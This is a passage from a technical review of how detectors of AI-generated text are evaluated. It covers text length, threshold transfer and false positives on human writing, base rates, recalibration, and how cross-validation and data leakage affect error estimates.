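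The matching dropped only 1% of the texts, which can hardly change the length distribution of either class. Either the human and machine answers in HC3 already had similar lengths, or the procedure used some machine answers more than once. Baidya and colleagues call the matching critical, but they didn't train any detectors on unmatched data for comparison. Detectors could also still use length as a cue, since a tolerance of 20% allows every machine answer to be slightly longer than the human answer it was paired with.

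*Local Entropy Fluctuations for Black-Box LLM-Generated Text Detection* (2026) uses a stricter method, which trims the longer text in each pair until both have the same number of tokens. The researchers first discarded human documents with fewer than 200 words from most of their datasets, so they lost short documents as well as the ends of long ones. Trimming can also introduce a new shortcut, because if the machine text is usually longer, it will usually be the one that stops mid-sentence.

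Ozaman tried to weaken the length cue without discarding passages. He cut half of the human training passages to lengths typical of machine texts, and 15% of both classes to excerpts of 40 to 120 words. At a threshold of 0.5, the share of 50-word human excerpts that the detector flagged fell from 26.9% to 13.2%. A threshold fitted to 50-word texts lowered it to 1.3%, but the detector then caught only 67% of 50-word machine excerpts. With the same kind of threshold and no length matching in training, it flagged 1.5% of the human excerpts and caught 79% of the machine ones. The fitted threshold evidently accounted for most of the drop in flagged human excerpts.

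### Texts longer than the detector can read

RoBERTa can process at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 English words, so the detectors that Shen and colleagues trained read only the beginning of longer texts. The best detector in *MAGE* (2023), a Longformer, can read 4,096 tokens. Its average recall on MAGE's test set was 90.5%, compared with 89.2% for their RoBERTa. On the four collections with texts by GPT-4, RoBERTa's recall fell to 76.0% and Longformer's to 75.8%.

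Reading eight times as much text therefore hardly improved detection on this benchmark. But the two models also differ in other ways, and many texts in MAGE, such as its five-sentence stories, are too short to need truncating. The comparison provides little evidence about theses or novels.

A detector that truncates its input scores a long document only on its opening. As Shen and colleagues point out, if a person wrote the first 512 tokens and a generator wrote the rest, the detector receives only human text. An editor can divide a long manuscript into sections and score each one, but can then expect more false alarms per manuscript, because each section could produce one.

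### Reporting scores by length

A single score for a test set of mixed-length texts hides these differences. A developer can sort the test texts into length bands and report, for each band, the number of human and machine texts, the AUROC, and the FPR and TPR at the threshold users will have. Ozaman recommends that a detector show the error rate for texts of the relevant length next to each result.

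Separate figures for each length also let users estimate error rates for their own mix of texts. If half of a school's human-written answers have 100 tokens and half have 400, the detector in the invented example has an FPR of 12.2% on the short answers and 1% on the long ones, or 6.6% overall.

Length bands need to be narrow where performance changes quickly with length. When Janga and Zhan used one threshold for all texts from 10 to 100 tokens, aiming for a 5% FPR, Binoculars flagged 10.6% of the shortest human texts and 1.4% of the longest. But narrow bands require more data. With 100 human texts for setting a 1% threshold, the true FPR in their simulations ranged from 0.02% to 3.7%, and even with 1,000 it ranged from 0.5% to 1.8%. Separate results for each domain are still needed within length bands. At 50 tokens, a log-probability threshold meant to give a 5% FPR flagged 13.2% of human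 Wikipedia passages and 0.8% of human news.

Bands also help to explain a generalisation gap. If a detector does well on 400-token validation texts and badly on a new collection of 100-token texts, the developer can cut the validation texts to 100 tokens and score them again. Any accuracy lost on the shortened texts comes from length, and most of the rest of the gap has another cause. This split is approximate because a text cut off at 100 tokens differs from a complete text of that length.

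For some length bands, the most accurate report is that the detector can't determine whether a text is machine-generated. Janga and Zhan propose withholding all verdicts at a given length if the upper end of the TPR's confidence interval is below a set minimum. This test is lenient, since a detector can pass even when its measured TPR is below the minimum. With a minimum of 50%, only Binoculars at 200 tokens passed, and with a minimum of 80%, no detector passed at any length.

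## Why can a detector rank texts well and still flag many human writers?

If every score rises by the same amount, the order of the texts and the AUROC stay the same, but more texts reach a fixed threshold. Developers usually choose that threshold on source data, so a change of domain or length can push many human texts over it while leaving the ranking intact.

### A shift that AUROC doesn't register

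Suppose a detector's scores for human texts and for machine texts in the source domain each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is 0 for human texts and 3 for machine texts. A threshold of 2.33 then gives an FPR of 1% and a TPR of 75%. In a new domain, both means rise by 1.5.

| | Source, threshold 2.33 | New domain, threshold 2.33 | New domain, threshold 3.83 |
|---|---|---|---|
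| AUROC | 0.983 | 0.983 | 0.983 |
| FPR | 1% | 20% | 1% |
| TPR | 75% | 98.5% | 75% |
| Accuracy on an equal mix | 87% | 89% | 87% |
| Machine-written share of flagged texts, if 10% of all texts are machine-written | 89% | 35% | 89% |

With the old threshold, the detector flags one human writer in five. It also catches more machine texts, so its accuracy on an equal mix of human and machine texts rises slightly. Someone who looked only at that accuracy would think the detector had improved.

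Raising the threshold by 1.5 restores all the original figures. TPR at 1% FPR on a new collection already includes this adjustment, because researchers set the threshold on that collection's own human texts. In this example, they would report a TPR of 75% for both domains and a generalisation gap of zero.

The scores can also shift down. If both means fell by 1.5, the old threshold would flag almost no human texts but catch only 20% of the machine texts.

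### How common machine texts are

The last row of the table also depends on the base rate, the share of all texts that are machine-written. If $\pi$ is the base rate, then

$$\text{machine-written share of flagged texts} = \frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}$$

Out of 1,000 texts, 100 of them machine-written, the detector flags 75 machine texts and 9 human ones in the source domain, and about 98 machine texts and 183 human ones in the new domain. If only 1% of texts were machine-written, 43% of flagged texts would be machine-written in the source domain and 5% in the new one. If half were machine-written, those shares would be 99% and 83%. A higher false positive rate therefore makes a flag least trustworthy where few people use generators.

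Counting flags is a poor way to find the base rate. In the new domain the detector flags 28% of texts, although only 10% are machine-written. Someone who knows the error rates can correct for them:

$$\pi = \frac{\text{flagged share} - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}$$

This gives the correct 10% with the new domain's error rates, but with the source's error rates it gives 37%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected count.

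Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate correction to 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. Their model lets the detectors' error rates vary with language, page length and type of site. They estimate that about 24% of pages in August 2026 contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was 11.6% on the most central sites in the web's link network and 27.5% on the least central, so a flag is weaker evidence of machine-generated text on a major institution's site than on a small business's.

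### Near-certain and wrong

Shen and colleagues found a severe case of this problem when they left out MAGE's domains one at a time. They pooled the predictions for 5,000 human and 5,000 machine texts from the ten left-out domains. Of the predictions, 99.4% were near-certain, with a machine probability of at most 0.05 or at least 0.95, but only 69% of these were right. The detectors gave 3,019 of the human texts (60.4%) a machine probability of at least 0.95.

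About 3,080 of the detectors' near-certain predictions were wrong, and almost all of these labelled human texts as machine-written. A university that raised its threshold from 0.5 to 0.95 would still flag three in five human writers.

The average AUROC over the ten domains was nevertheless 0.934, because most machine texts scored even closer to 1. If a human text scores 0.97 and a machine text scores 0.9999, the two are in the right order, but both are above any threshold a user would be likely to choose.

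Training pushes a detector toward extreme scores because, once it separates its training texts, it can reduce the loss further by moving its outputs closer to 0 and 1. The loss does not constrain its outputs on a domain absent from the training data. An output of 0.99 therefore cannot be read as a 99% probability there, even if that reading was nearly correct on the validation split.

Shen and colleagues argue that testing at a low FPR exposes this failure. It does so partly, since the drop in TPR at 1% FPR means that the detectors ranked the highest-scoring texts less well. But because the threshold was reset on each left-out domain, the FPR was always about 1%, and the TPR didn't show that 60% of human texts had scored at least 0.95. To show that, a developer has to keep the source threshold and report the FPR it produces on the new texts.

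### Thresholds carried to new data

*RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) reports how often existing detectors flagged human texts from eight domains at common thresholds. The RoBERTa detector released with HC3 flagged 15.8% at a threshold of 0.5 and still 10.4% at 0.95. The larger of OpenAI's two GPT-2 detectors flagged 2.9% and 0.25% at the same thresholds. *RAID* also states that fine-tuned detectors never had a false positive rate below 1% at these thresholds, but the 0.25% figure contradicts this.

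The threshold for flagging 5% of human texts also varied widely between domains. For RADAR, it was 0.016 on recipes and 0.997 on film reviews. Dugan and colleagues concluded that anyone using an open fine-tuned detector should first calibrate it on human texts from the target domain.

Later studies measured what happens without that step. Mady and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Augmented Transformers for Robust AI-Text Detection Across Domains and Generators*, trained detectors on HC3 Plus, which adds translations, summaries and paraphrases to HC3's questions and answers. They chose one threshold per detector on validation texts and kept it for M4. One detector was a fine-tuned RoBERTa, and another was a fine-tuned BERT, an older model of the same kind. On HC3 Plus's ordinary answers, their balanced accuracy (average recall over the two classes) was 99.5% and 98.3%. The table shows their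 results on M4:

| M4 domain | RoBERTa, FPR | RoBERTa, TPR | BERT, FPR | BERT, TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 51.6% | 89.3% | 9.9% | 84.7% |
| WikiHow | 49.2% | 79.3% | 6.6% | 68.1% |
| Reddit | 46.1% | 93.8% | 0.9% | 72.4% |
| arXiv | 0.0% | 84.6% | 41.5% | 80.2% |
| Peer reviews | 0.7% | 79.3% | 0.0% | 49.8% |

RoBERTa flags about half the human texts in three domains and almost none in the other two. BERT had the same training texts and the same procedure for choosing a threshold, but its worst domain is arXiv, where RoBERTa flags no human texts. The line breaks in M4's human abstracts may explain this difference, since BERT's tokenizer, unlike RoBERTa's, discards them. Mady and colleagues did not test this explanation.

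Their best detector, which combined DeBERTa-v3 with 30 linguistic features, had an AUROC of 0.944 on M4 but flagged 18.6% of the human texts. The problem was already visible in the source data, HC3 Plus, where the detector flagged only 0.6% of human texts among the ordinary answers but 18.2% in the part with paraphrases and other rewrites. The researchers had chosen the threshold to maximise balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to the rates of flagged human texts and missed machine texts. At the same threshold, the detector flagged 24.4% of 469,008 arXiv paragraphs from before 2022.

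The FPR on new data can also depend on the random seed used in training. When Mady and colleagues trained this detector with five seeds, the share of human texts it flagged had a standard deviation of 0.06 percentage points on HC3 Plus's ordinary answers and 4.6 points on M4. Balanced accuracy on M4 varied by only 1 point, because runs that flagged more human texts also tended to catch more machine texts.

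Zero-shot detectors have the same problem. *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026) set thresholds for eight of them so that each flagged 5% of human texts on one benchmark, GEN, then applied the same thresholds to two others, HART and DetectRL-X. Binoculars flagged 6.6% of human texts on HART and 30.2% on DetectRL-X. Four more detectors flagged between 22% and 25% on DetectRL-X.

The old threshold can make a detector seem much more sensitive than it is. Binoculars caught 57% of DetectRL-X's machine texts with the GEN threshold, but only 9% with a threshold that flagged 5% of the human texts. A detector whose false positive rate stays low can still miss most machine texts. On DetectRL-X, the log-probability detector flagged 3.9% of the human texts but caught only 6.9% of the machine texts.

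The paper's own detector, CPD, compares how much the earlier context raises each token's probability with the increase expected under a language model. It did best on DetectRL-X, where it flagged 7.0% of human texts and 70% of machine-generated ones. At the same threshold, it flagged 11.8% of human texts in Spanish.

Visokay and colleagues set the threshold of an open version of Pangram's detector to give a 1% false positive rate on human-written benchmark texts. They then ran the detector on ordinary web pages from before 2022, when language models had written very little of the web. It flagged 4.5% of English-only pages and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language. The false positives clustered on particular websites, which suggests that page templates triggered many of them.

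Pangram's commercial detector flagged only 2 of 20,100 randomly chosen pages from the same period, while the open version flagged 1,593. On RAID, the commercial detector still caught 96% of the machine texts that the open version caught. Poor threshold transfer is common, but at least one commercial detector avoided it on web pages.

### Setting a new threshold

Recalibration means choosing a new threshold without retraining the detector. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) describes a procedure that needs only human texts. The user scores human texts from the target domain, sorts the scores, and sets the threshold so that only a permitted share of the texts score above it. If that share is 1%, ten of 1,000 texts may score above the threshold.

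The true FPR will differ from the target, because another sample of human texts would have given another threshold. If the scores have no ties and the texts are a random sample from the target domain, the size of this error doesn't depend on the shape of the score distribution. For a target of 1%:

| Human texts | Allowed above threshold | Average true FPR | Range for 95% of samples |
|---|---|---|---|
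| 100 | 1 | 2.0% | 0.24% to 5.4% |
| 300 | 3 | 1.3% | 0.36% to 2.9% |
| 1,000 | 10 | 1.1% | 0.55% to 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 1.0% | 0.82% to 1.2% |

The average is above 1% because the expected FPR is $(k+1)/(m+1)$ when $k$ of $m$ texts score above the threshold. Ozaman saw a similar excess when he fitted 1% thresholds on a few hundred Kazakh passages and tested them on other passages. Allowing one fewer text above the threshold lowers the average to 1% or slightly less, but the FPR still varies around that average. Janga and Zhan calibrated their detectors so that the FPR would average 5%, and it did over 300 random splits of their data. In individual splits, the log-probability detector's FPR on 10-token texts mostly ranged from 3.6% to 6.7%.

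A hundred texts are therefore too few to set a 1% threshold, and a thousand give only a rough one. The texts also have to be independent. False positives cluster by website, so a thousand pages from ten sites contain much less information than a thousand pages from different sites.

Human writing also changes over time, so Visokay and colleagues let the error rates in their model change after the pre-2022 period they used for calibration.

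A threshold that keeps the overall false-positive rate (FPR) low can still flag too many texts from one group of human writers. *NormDetect* (Cui, Meng and Tang, 2026) set thresholds for a 0.1% FPR on 3,000 human texts, divided equally among RAID's eight domains, then tested each detector on 7,521 other human texts. A detector passed if the 95% upper confidence limit on its FPR was at most 1% in every domain. Ten of the 17 existing detectors failed with Binoculars' usual pair of language models, although none flagged more than 0.35% of the human texts overall.

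Failing this check doesn't prove that a detector is unfair to a domain. RADAR failed after flagging only 2 of the 7,521 texts. Its upper limit of 1.20% implies that both were among the 521 film reviews, and with two flags, that sample is too small to rule out an FPR above 1%. Even with no flags, a domain needs at least 299 human texts to bring the upper limit below 1%.

### What a new threshold cannot fix

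Su, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *READER*, estimated how much accuracy detectors lose when they use one threshold for all domains. They tested detectors on texts from MAGE's ten domains and a collection of rewritten texts, first with the best single threshold and then with the best threshold for each domain. Separate thresholds raised Fast-DetectGPT's accuracy from 72.1% to 85.5% and a fine-tuned RoBERTa's from 59.6% to 81.8%. These figures are optimistic because the researchers chose the thresholds on the test texts. Some of the gain could also come from differences between domains in the mix of human and machine texts, which a separate threshold can exploit. Even with separate thresholds, the two detectors misclassified 14.5% and 18.2% of the texts.

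A new threshold can't correct errors in the ranking. Suppose the human mean in the worked example rises by 1.5 while the machine mean stays at 3. The AUROC falls from 0.983 to 0.856. Raising the threshold to 3.83 brings the FPR back to 1%, but the TPR is then 20%, so the detector misses four-fifths of the machine texts.

If a detector tends to score human texts as more machine-like than machine-written ones, no threshold above which it flags texts will separate the two. Dugan and colleagues tested the detector RADAR with a separate threshold for each domain, set so that it flagged 5% of human texts. It caught 88.5% of machine-written recipes but only 14.1% of machine-written film reviews. It caught 0.4% of ChatGPT's film reviews, far fewer than the 5% that random scores would catch.

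Tied scores can also prevent a user from setting a low FPR, such as 1%. If a detector gives its maximum score to 10% of human texts, the user can flag all of those texts or none of them, so the FPR is at least 10% unless the detector flags nothing.

A developer can find out whether the threshold or the ranking causes the errors by testing a detector with both its original threshold and a recalibrated one. *CrisisFake* (2026), a benchmark of social media posts about disasters, does this with a separate set of 6,000 posts for calibration. If the new threshold returns both error rates to their earlier levels, the old threshold was the problem. If it lowers the FPR but the detector then misses most machine texts, the scores no longer separate the classes well. This comparison requires machine texts from the new domain as well as human ones, because human texts alone can't show how many machine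 texts a threshold will catch. The result may not hold for another generator.

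## What does ordinary cross-validation estimate?

A developer with only a few thousand labelled texts can't spare many for validation, and the score then depends on which texts are chosen. K-fold cross-validation eases both problems by using every text for validation once. It estimates how well detectors trained on texts from one pool do, on average, on more texts from that pool, but not how well they would do on texts from another.

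### The procedure

The developer shuffles $n$ labelled texts and divides them into $K$ equal parts, called folds, usually five or ten. She sets the first fold aside, trains a detector on the others, and records its errors on the first fold. She then does the same for each remaining fold, training a new detector from scratch every time. Every text ends up with one result, from a detector that did not train on it. If $e_i$ is 1 when text $i$ gets the wrong label and 0 when it gets the right one, the cross-validation estimate of the error rate is

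$$\widehat{\text{Err}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e_i$$

With 2,000 texts and ten folds, she trains ten detectors on 1,800 texts each and tests each on the remaining 200. A single 90:10 split would also leave 200 texts for testing, and if the true error rate were 8%, its estimate would typically be off by about 1.9 percentage points by chance. Averaging over all 2,000 texts would reduce this to about 0.6 points if the errors were independent, but it requires training ten detectors instead of one.

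She normally discards the ten detectors and trains a final one on all 2,000 texts. The final detector has slightly more training data than each of the ten had, so cross-validation tends to overstate its error a little. *Cross-validation* (Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani, 2022) reports a simulation with 90 observations in which the error rate averaged 25.6% and the cross-validation estimate averaged 27.5%.

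### Which detector does the estimate describe?

The developer wants to know the error rate of her final detector. But she could have drawn a different 2,000 texts from the same population and trained a slightly different detector, so there is also an average error rate over all the detectors she might have trained. Bates and colleagues proved that, for one simple kind of model, cross-validation estimates this average better than it estimates the error of the final model.

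Their proof covers ordinary least squares, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of inputs and chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training data. The differences between the observed and fitted values are called residuals. If the true relationship is linear and the noise is normally distributed with constant variance, the residuals contain no information about how far the fitted weights are from the true ones. For a given set of inputs, the cross-validation estimate depends only on the residuals and the model's true error depends only on the fitted weights, so the two are statistically independent. The cross-validation estimate is therefore no higher than usual when chance has produced an unusually bad model.

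One odd consequence is that if two researchers have datasets with the same inputs but different random noise in the outputs, the first could judge her model as accurately with the second's cross-validation estimate as with her own.

Detectors are not least-squares models, and the proof doesn't extend to them. In simulations with logistic regression, Bates and colleagues found a small positive correlation between the estimate and the error of the model in hand, and they found a weak one when they used regularisation, which penalises large weights. Nobody has shown how strong the correlation is for a fine-tuned RoBERTa.

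The distinction may not matter much on the source population, because detectors trained the same way tend to have similar error rates there. It can matter more on new texts, where changing only the random seed shifted the false-positive rate of Mady and colleagues' detector by several percentage points.

### Why the usual interval is too narrow

A developer who reports an error rate should also report its uncertainty. The usual 95% interval is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, and the usual standard error is the standard deviation of the $e_i$ divided by $\sqrt{n}$. This formula assumes that the errors on different texts are independent.

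In cross-validation they aren't. One detector tests all the texts in a fold, so if that detector is unusually bad, they all suffer. Detectors for different folds also have most of their training data in common. With ten folds, each trains on nine, and any two of them share eight. Let $a_1$ be the variance of a single error, $a_2$ the covariance between errors in the same fold, and $a_3$ the covariance between errors in different folds. If each fold holds $m = n/K$ texts, the variance of the estimate is

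$$\text{var}(\widehat{\text{Err}}) = \frac{a_1 + (m-1)\,a_2 + (n-m)\,a_3}{n}$$

The usual formula keeps only $a_1$ and drops both covariances. The covariances are typically positive, and even tiny ones matter because there are so many pairs of texts. With 1,000 texts, covariances a thousandth the size of $a_1$ double the variance.

Bates and colleagues simulated a logistic regression with 90 observations and 1,000 features, of which only four mattered. The usual 90% confidence intervals missed the true error rate 31% of the time instead of 10%, and would have had to be about 1.6 times as wide to be correct. The problem shrinks as the dataset grows. For least squares with 20 inputs, the usual intervals were poor until there were about 400 observations. The problem is therefore most serious for small corpora with many features, such as a few hundred essays in a rare language.

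### Nested cross-validation

A single run of cross-validation can't supply an unbiased estimate of its own variance, as Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004. Bates and colleagues get around this by repeating the procedure inside itself. (Many developers use the term "nested cross-validation" for a different procedure, in which the inner rounds choose a model's settings.)

Their scheme begins by setting one fold aside and running ordinary cross-validation on the rest, which gives an estimate of the error rate. The developer then trains a detector on all the remaining folds and measures its actual error rate on the fold she set aside. The squared difference between the two figures has two sources: the estimate is imperfect, and the fold is only a finite sample. She can calculate the second part from the errors in the fold and subtract it. In symbols, if $\text{Err}_{XY}$ is the true error rate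 of the detector trained on the remaining folds and $\bar{e}_{out}$ is its measured error rate on the fold set aside,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\text{Err}}-\text{Err}_{XY})^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(\widehat{\text{Err}}-\bar{e}_{out})^2\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[(\bar{e}_{out}-\text{Err}_{XY})^2\big]$$

Suppose the inner cross-validation gives an error rate of 6% and the detector gets 8% of 200 set-aside texts wrong. The squared difference is 4 squared percentage points. Chance alone would produce about 3.7 with this many texts, so the remaining 0.3 is attributed to error in the cross-validation estimate. A single figure is very noisy and can be negative, so the developer repeats the calculation for every fold and for many random divisions into folds, then averages the results. The square root of the average, after a small adjustment for sample size, replaces the usual standard error.

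In another simulation with 90 observations and 1,000 features, the usual 90% confidence intervals missed the fitted model's error 28% of the time, compared with 13% for the intervals from nested cross-validation. The nested intervals were about 1.5 times as wide.

Nested cross-validation requires too many model fits to be practical for large detectors. Cao and Stringer (2026), in *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression*, give the number as $LK(K+1)/2$ for $K$ folds and $L$ repetitions. With five folds and the 200 repetitions that Bates and colleagues used, that is 3,000 fits. If fine-tuning a detector takes an hour, they would take 125 days on one machine. Cao and Stringer reduce the work to a single fit, but only for some penalised regression models with squared error, which excludes RoBERTa. The full scheme is practical for a logistic regression on a few dozen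 features.

### No fold comes from a new population

A correct interval still applies only to the population the texts were drawn from. Each fold is a random sample of the corpus, so it has nearly the same mix of generators, domains, lengths and formatting as the folds used for training. The formulas above don't include the target population $\mathcal{D}_{target}$. Nested cross-validation has the same limitation, because the fold it sets aside comes from the same corpus.

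The COLING competition shows how large the omission can be. The English baseline was 96.2% accurate on 261,758 development texts, so the usual 95% interval is

$$96.2\% \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.962 \times 0.038}{261{,}758}} = 96.2\% \pm 0.07 \text{ points}$$

On the final test, its accuracy was 21.3 points lower, a drop about 290 times the half-width of the interval. Wang and colleagues used a single random split, so overlap between training folds can't explain the discrepancy. Near-duplicates among the development texts would make the true interval wider, but even ten copies of every text would widen it to only about 0.23 points either way. The interval would reach 21.3 points either way only if the development set contained about three independent texts.

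Replacing the single split with ten-fold cross-validation would hardly have changed the organisers' estimate of 96.2%, and they would have had to train ten detectors. Each fold of the combined training and development texts would have contained about 87,000 texts, so the random assignment of texts to folds would have changed a fold's accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points.

Pudasaini and colleagues ran ten-fold cross-validation on the PAN 2025 data. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of F1 across the folds for four classifiers. It also shows the F1 that the same kinds of classifier achieved on COLING after training on PAN. XGBoost builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

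| Classifier | Cross-validation on PAN | Trained on PAN, tested on COLING |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 0.975 ± 0.004 | 0.766 |
| XGBoost | 0.974 ± 0.003 | 0.672 |
| Random forest | 0.960 ± 0.004 | 0.749 |
| Logistic regression | 0.954 ± 0.003 | 0.765 |

The researchers took the small standard deviations as a sign of "robust generalization across data splits". That is true of random splits of PAN, but the losses on COLING were 19 to 30 points.

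The ranking of the classifiers didn't hold on COLING either. Logistic regression came last in cross-validation, and its deficit was significant in paired t-tests (p < 0.0001). On COLING it equalled the best classifier, while XGBoost fell from a close second to last. The t-tests treat the ten folds as independent, so the p-values are probably too small, but a better test on the same folds couldn't have predicted this reversal. The order on COLING doesn't show which classifier is best for new texts, because a program that labelled everything as machine-written could score about as well as the top two.

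### Leakage within a corpus

Cross-validation can also give a wrong estimate of performance on new texts from the same pool. This happens when information about the test texts reaches the detector during training, which statisticians call leakage. A random split assigns texts individually, so related texts often end up in both the training and test data.

Exact and near-exact copies are the simplest case. Voznyuk and Grabovoy found that M4's arXiv collection stores each human abstract once for each of its five generators, so its 15,000 human texts contain about 3,000 different abstracts. In five-fold cross-validation, a copy in the test fold would have at least one other copy in the training folds 99.8% of the time. Wang and colleagues removed repeated texts when they merged the COLING sources, but Voznyuk and Grabovoy still measured an exact-duplicate rate of 28% among COLING's peer reviews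 when they ignored differences in spacing and line breaks, and 55% when they also counted near-duplicates.

Texts can also be related without being copies. Two reviews of one paper mention the same method and datasets, so a detector that has memorised these details from a machine-written review may recognise them in another. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) describes the same problem in a related task, detecting false statements by language models. Its dataset has several questions about each scientist, and a random split puts questions about one person in both the training and test sets. The paper therefore bases its main results on splits that keep each person's questions together.

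A human text and its machine counterpart are related too, but they have opposite labels. If the human text is in training, a detector that has memorised its subject will tend to mislabel the counterpart as human, so this kind of leakage can lower the validation score. It can raise the score instead when one human text has many machine counterparts, because a machine text in the validation split would then have many relatives in training with the same label. In MAGE, generators continued the first 30 tokens of human texts, and the numbers in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse* (2025) imply up to 33 machine texts for each human text used in this way, before filtering. A split that ignored these relationships would put the human text and its 33 counterparts all in the same part less than once in a thousand times.

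Preprocessing causes leakage when a developer fits it to all the data before dividing them into folds. Suppose she has 100 texts, half of them written by humans, and 1,000 yes-or-no features that have nothing to do with authorship. By chance, the best feature will match the labels on about two-thirds of the texts. If she picks that feature before cross-validating, she will get an accuracy of about 67% from a detector whose true accuracy is 50%. She can avoid this by choosing the feature again in each round, using only the training folds. The same rule applies to choosing a vocabulary, scaling features or setting a threshold.

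### Splitting by source document

Developers can keep related texts in the same fold by splitting the data by source document instead of by individual text. They give each human text an identifier for the document it came from, and each machine text the identifier of the document that supplied its title, question or opening. They then merge the identifiers of near-duplicates and randomly assign each group of texts that share an identifier to a fold.

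Shen and colleagues grouped the IntelLabs peer reviews by paper in this way. They divided reviews from a pool of 2,000 papers between training and validation. The benchmark's test split covered 5,406 other papers, and they checked that no paper appeared in more than one of the benchmark's splits. Grouping also makes the number of papers, rather than the number of reviews, the sample size that matters for the interval. The validation split was a tenth of the training and validation total, so it covered at most about 200 papers.

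If a corpus has no reliable identifiers, researchers must search for overlapping wording. *DAMASHA* (2025), which introduces a dataset of texts that mix human and machine writing, discarded pairs of texts across splits if they shared more than 30% of their n-grams (short word sequences). It also kept articles from the same corpus apart and put all the outputs from one generation batch in the same split.

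Voznyuk and Grabovoy measured how much difference such a split makes. They grouped near-duplicates in their ten scientific collections, kept each group on one side, and compared the results with those from a random split:

| Detector and split | Own collection, macro-F1 | Other collections, macro-F1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, random | 0.986 | 0.666 | 0.320 |
| RoBERTa, duplicates together | 0.981 | 0.662 | 0.320 |
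| DeBERTa, random | 0.884 | 0.653 | 0.231 |
| DeBERTa, duplicates together | 0.878 | 0.649 | 0.229 |

Keeping duplicates together lowered the score on a detector's own collection by only 0.005 for RoBERTa and 0.006 for DeBERTa, and the generalisation gap barely changed. Duplicates therefore don't explain the gap in these collections. The collections with the most duplicates also didn't consistently show the largest losses.

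The effect could be larger in some collections than these averages suggest. On M4's arXiv abstracts, where duplicates are common, one comparison showed a drop from 0.740 to 0.687. Voznyuk and Grabovoy attribute it to variation between training seeds, but with only three seeds they couldn't rule out a real loss of a few points. RoBERTa's results on these abstracts are weak evidence about duplicates, because line breaks alone gave it a near-perfect score that memorised copies could hardly raise.

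Duplicates also make a score look more precise than it is. With a false-positive rate of 5%, the usual 95% confidence interval for 15,000 human texts is 0.35 percentage points either way. If those texts are 3,000 abstracts with five copies of each, the interval should be about 0.78 points either way.

Splitting by document still leaves the same topics in both the training and test sets. *AI Generated Text Detection* (2026) combined HC3 with a collection of short essays, giving 124,195 texts on 20 topics. After a random split, even a logistic regression had an implausibly high accuracy, which the paper attributes to vocabulary specific to each topic. It calls this leakage and assigns each topic as a whole to training, validation or test, with seven topics in the test set. But if related texts are kept on the same side of a random split, the higher score is a fair estimate for new texts on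 those 20 topics and is misleading only as an estimate for texts on other topics.

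## How is cross-validation grouped by generator, domain or dataset?

A split that keeps each topic entirely in the training set or entirely in the test set measures how well a detector does on topics it didn't train on, but the result depends on which topics are in the test set. Grouped cross-validation repeats the split until every group has been the test set once. The groups can be topics, domains, generators or datasets. The developer should group the data by whichever of these will be new when people use the detector.

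### The procedure

A university that sets the same kind of essay every year but expects students to use new chatbots should group its folds by generator. A news publisher that wants to start checking fiction should group them by domain. A company that sells its detector to anyone should group them by dataset, because a new customer's texts will differ from the training texts in several ways at once.

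The developer removes every text in the first group, trains a detector on the rest and scores it on the removed group. She then puts the group back, removes the next one and trains again from scratch. With ten domains she trains ten detectors, each on nine domains. If $f_{-g}$ is the detector trained without group $g$, $T_g$ is the set of test texts from that group and $S$ is the metric, the estimate over $G$ groups is

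$$\widehat{S}_{\text{group}} = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{g=1}^{G} S(f_{-g},\, T_g)$$

Some researchers do the reverse and train on one group at a time. *C-HAT-Bench* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, trains a detector on each of five domains and tests it on all five. This method suits a developer who has only one source of texts. If a developer will train on all five domains, it leaves out most of the training data and probably underestimates the final detector's accuracy.

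The formula computes a score within each fold before averaging. Pooling the test texts to compute one AUROC would compare scores from different detectors, which may not be on the same scale. For example, one detector might give every human text 0.1 and every machine text 0.4, while another gives every human text 0.6 and every machine text 0.9. Each ranks its own fold perfectly, so the average AUROC is 1. In the pooled set, the first fold's machine texts score below the second fold's human texts, and the AUROC drops to 0.75 if the folds are the same size and equally balanced. Pooling can also inflate the AUROC, for example if the folds with more machine texts have higher scores overall. It distorts the FPR at a fixed threshold such as 0.5 less, because it only gives larger groups more weight.

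Papers also differ in how they weight the groups when averaging their scores. *MD-ProTector* (Han, Hong and colleagues, 2026) gives every group the same weight, while *MAGE* reports weighted averages. In *MD-ProTector*'s tests on the MAGE benchmark, the OPT family has 16,024 test texts and GLM-130B has 1,838, mainly because MAGE includes nine OPT models and one GLM. A plain fine-tuned RoBERTa had a mean recall of 89.8% over the seven model families with equal weights. Weighting by the number of texts would give 89.2%. The difference is small here, but equal weights are easier to defend, since the next generator is no more likely to resemble OPT just because the benchmark has more OPT texts.

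### Which models and datasets belong together

Related models should form one group, because a left-out model is only partly new to a detector trained on a related one. *Deciphering Textual Authenticity* (2024), an early use of the method, trained detectors on text from four generators and tested them on text from a fifth. When ChatGPT was left out, the training data still included text from davinci-003, another OpenAI model.

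*HACo-Det* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also split its data by individual model, in a study of documents that generators had partly rewritten. The paper gives conflicting accounts of which side of the split was used for training, but in both, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini are on opposite sides. In the GPT-4o-mini test, a fine-tuned DeBERTa labelled sentences with an F1 of 0.968, compared with 0.966 when the test involved no new kind of data. The similarity between the two GPT models may have helped, but the F1 was even higher, at 0.976, in the test for Llama 3, which had no close relative among the four generators.

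MAGE sorts its 27 models into seven families by source. This is sensible but imperfect, because models from different organisations can share an ancestor. MAGE puts T0 in the BigScience family and FLAN-T5 in a family of its own, although both are further-trained versions of Google's T5. When a fold leaves out FLAN-T5, the detector therefore still trains on text from a close relative.

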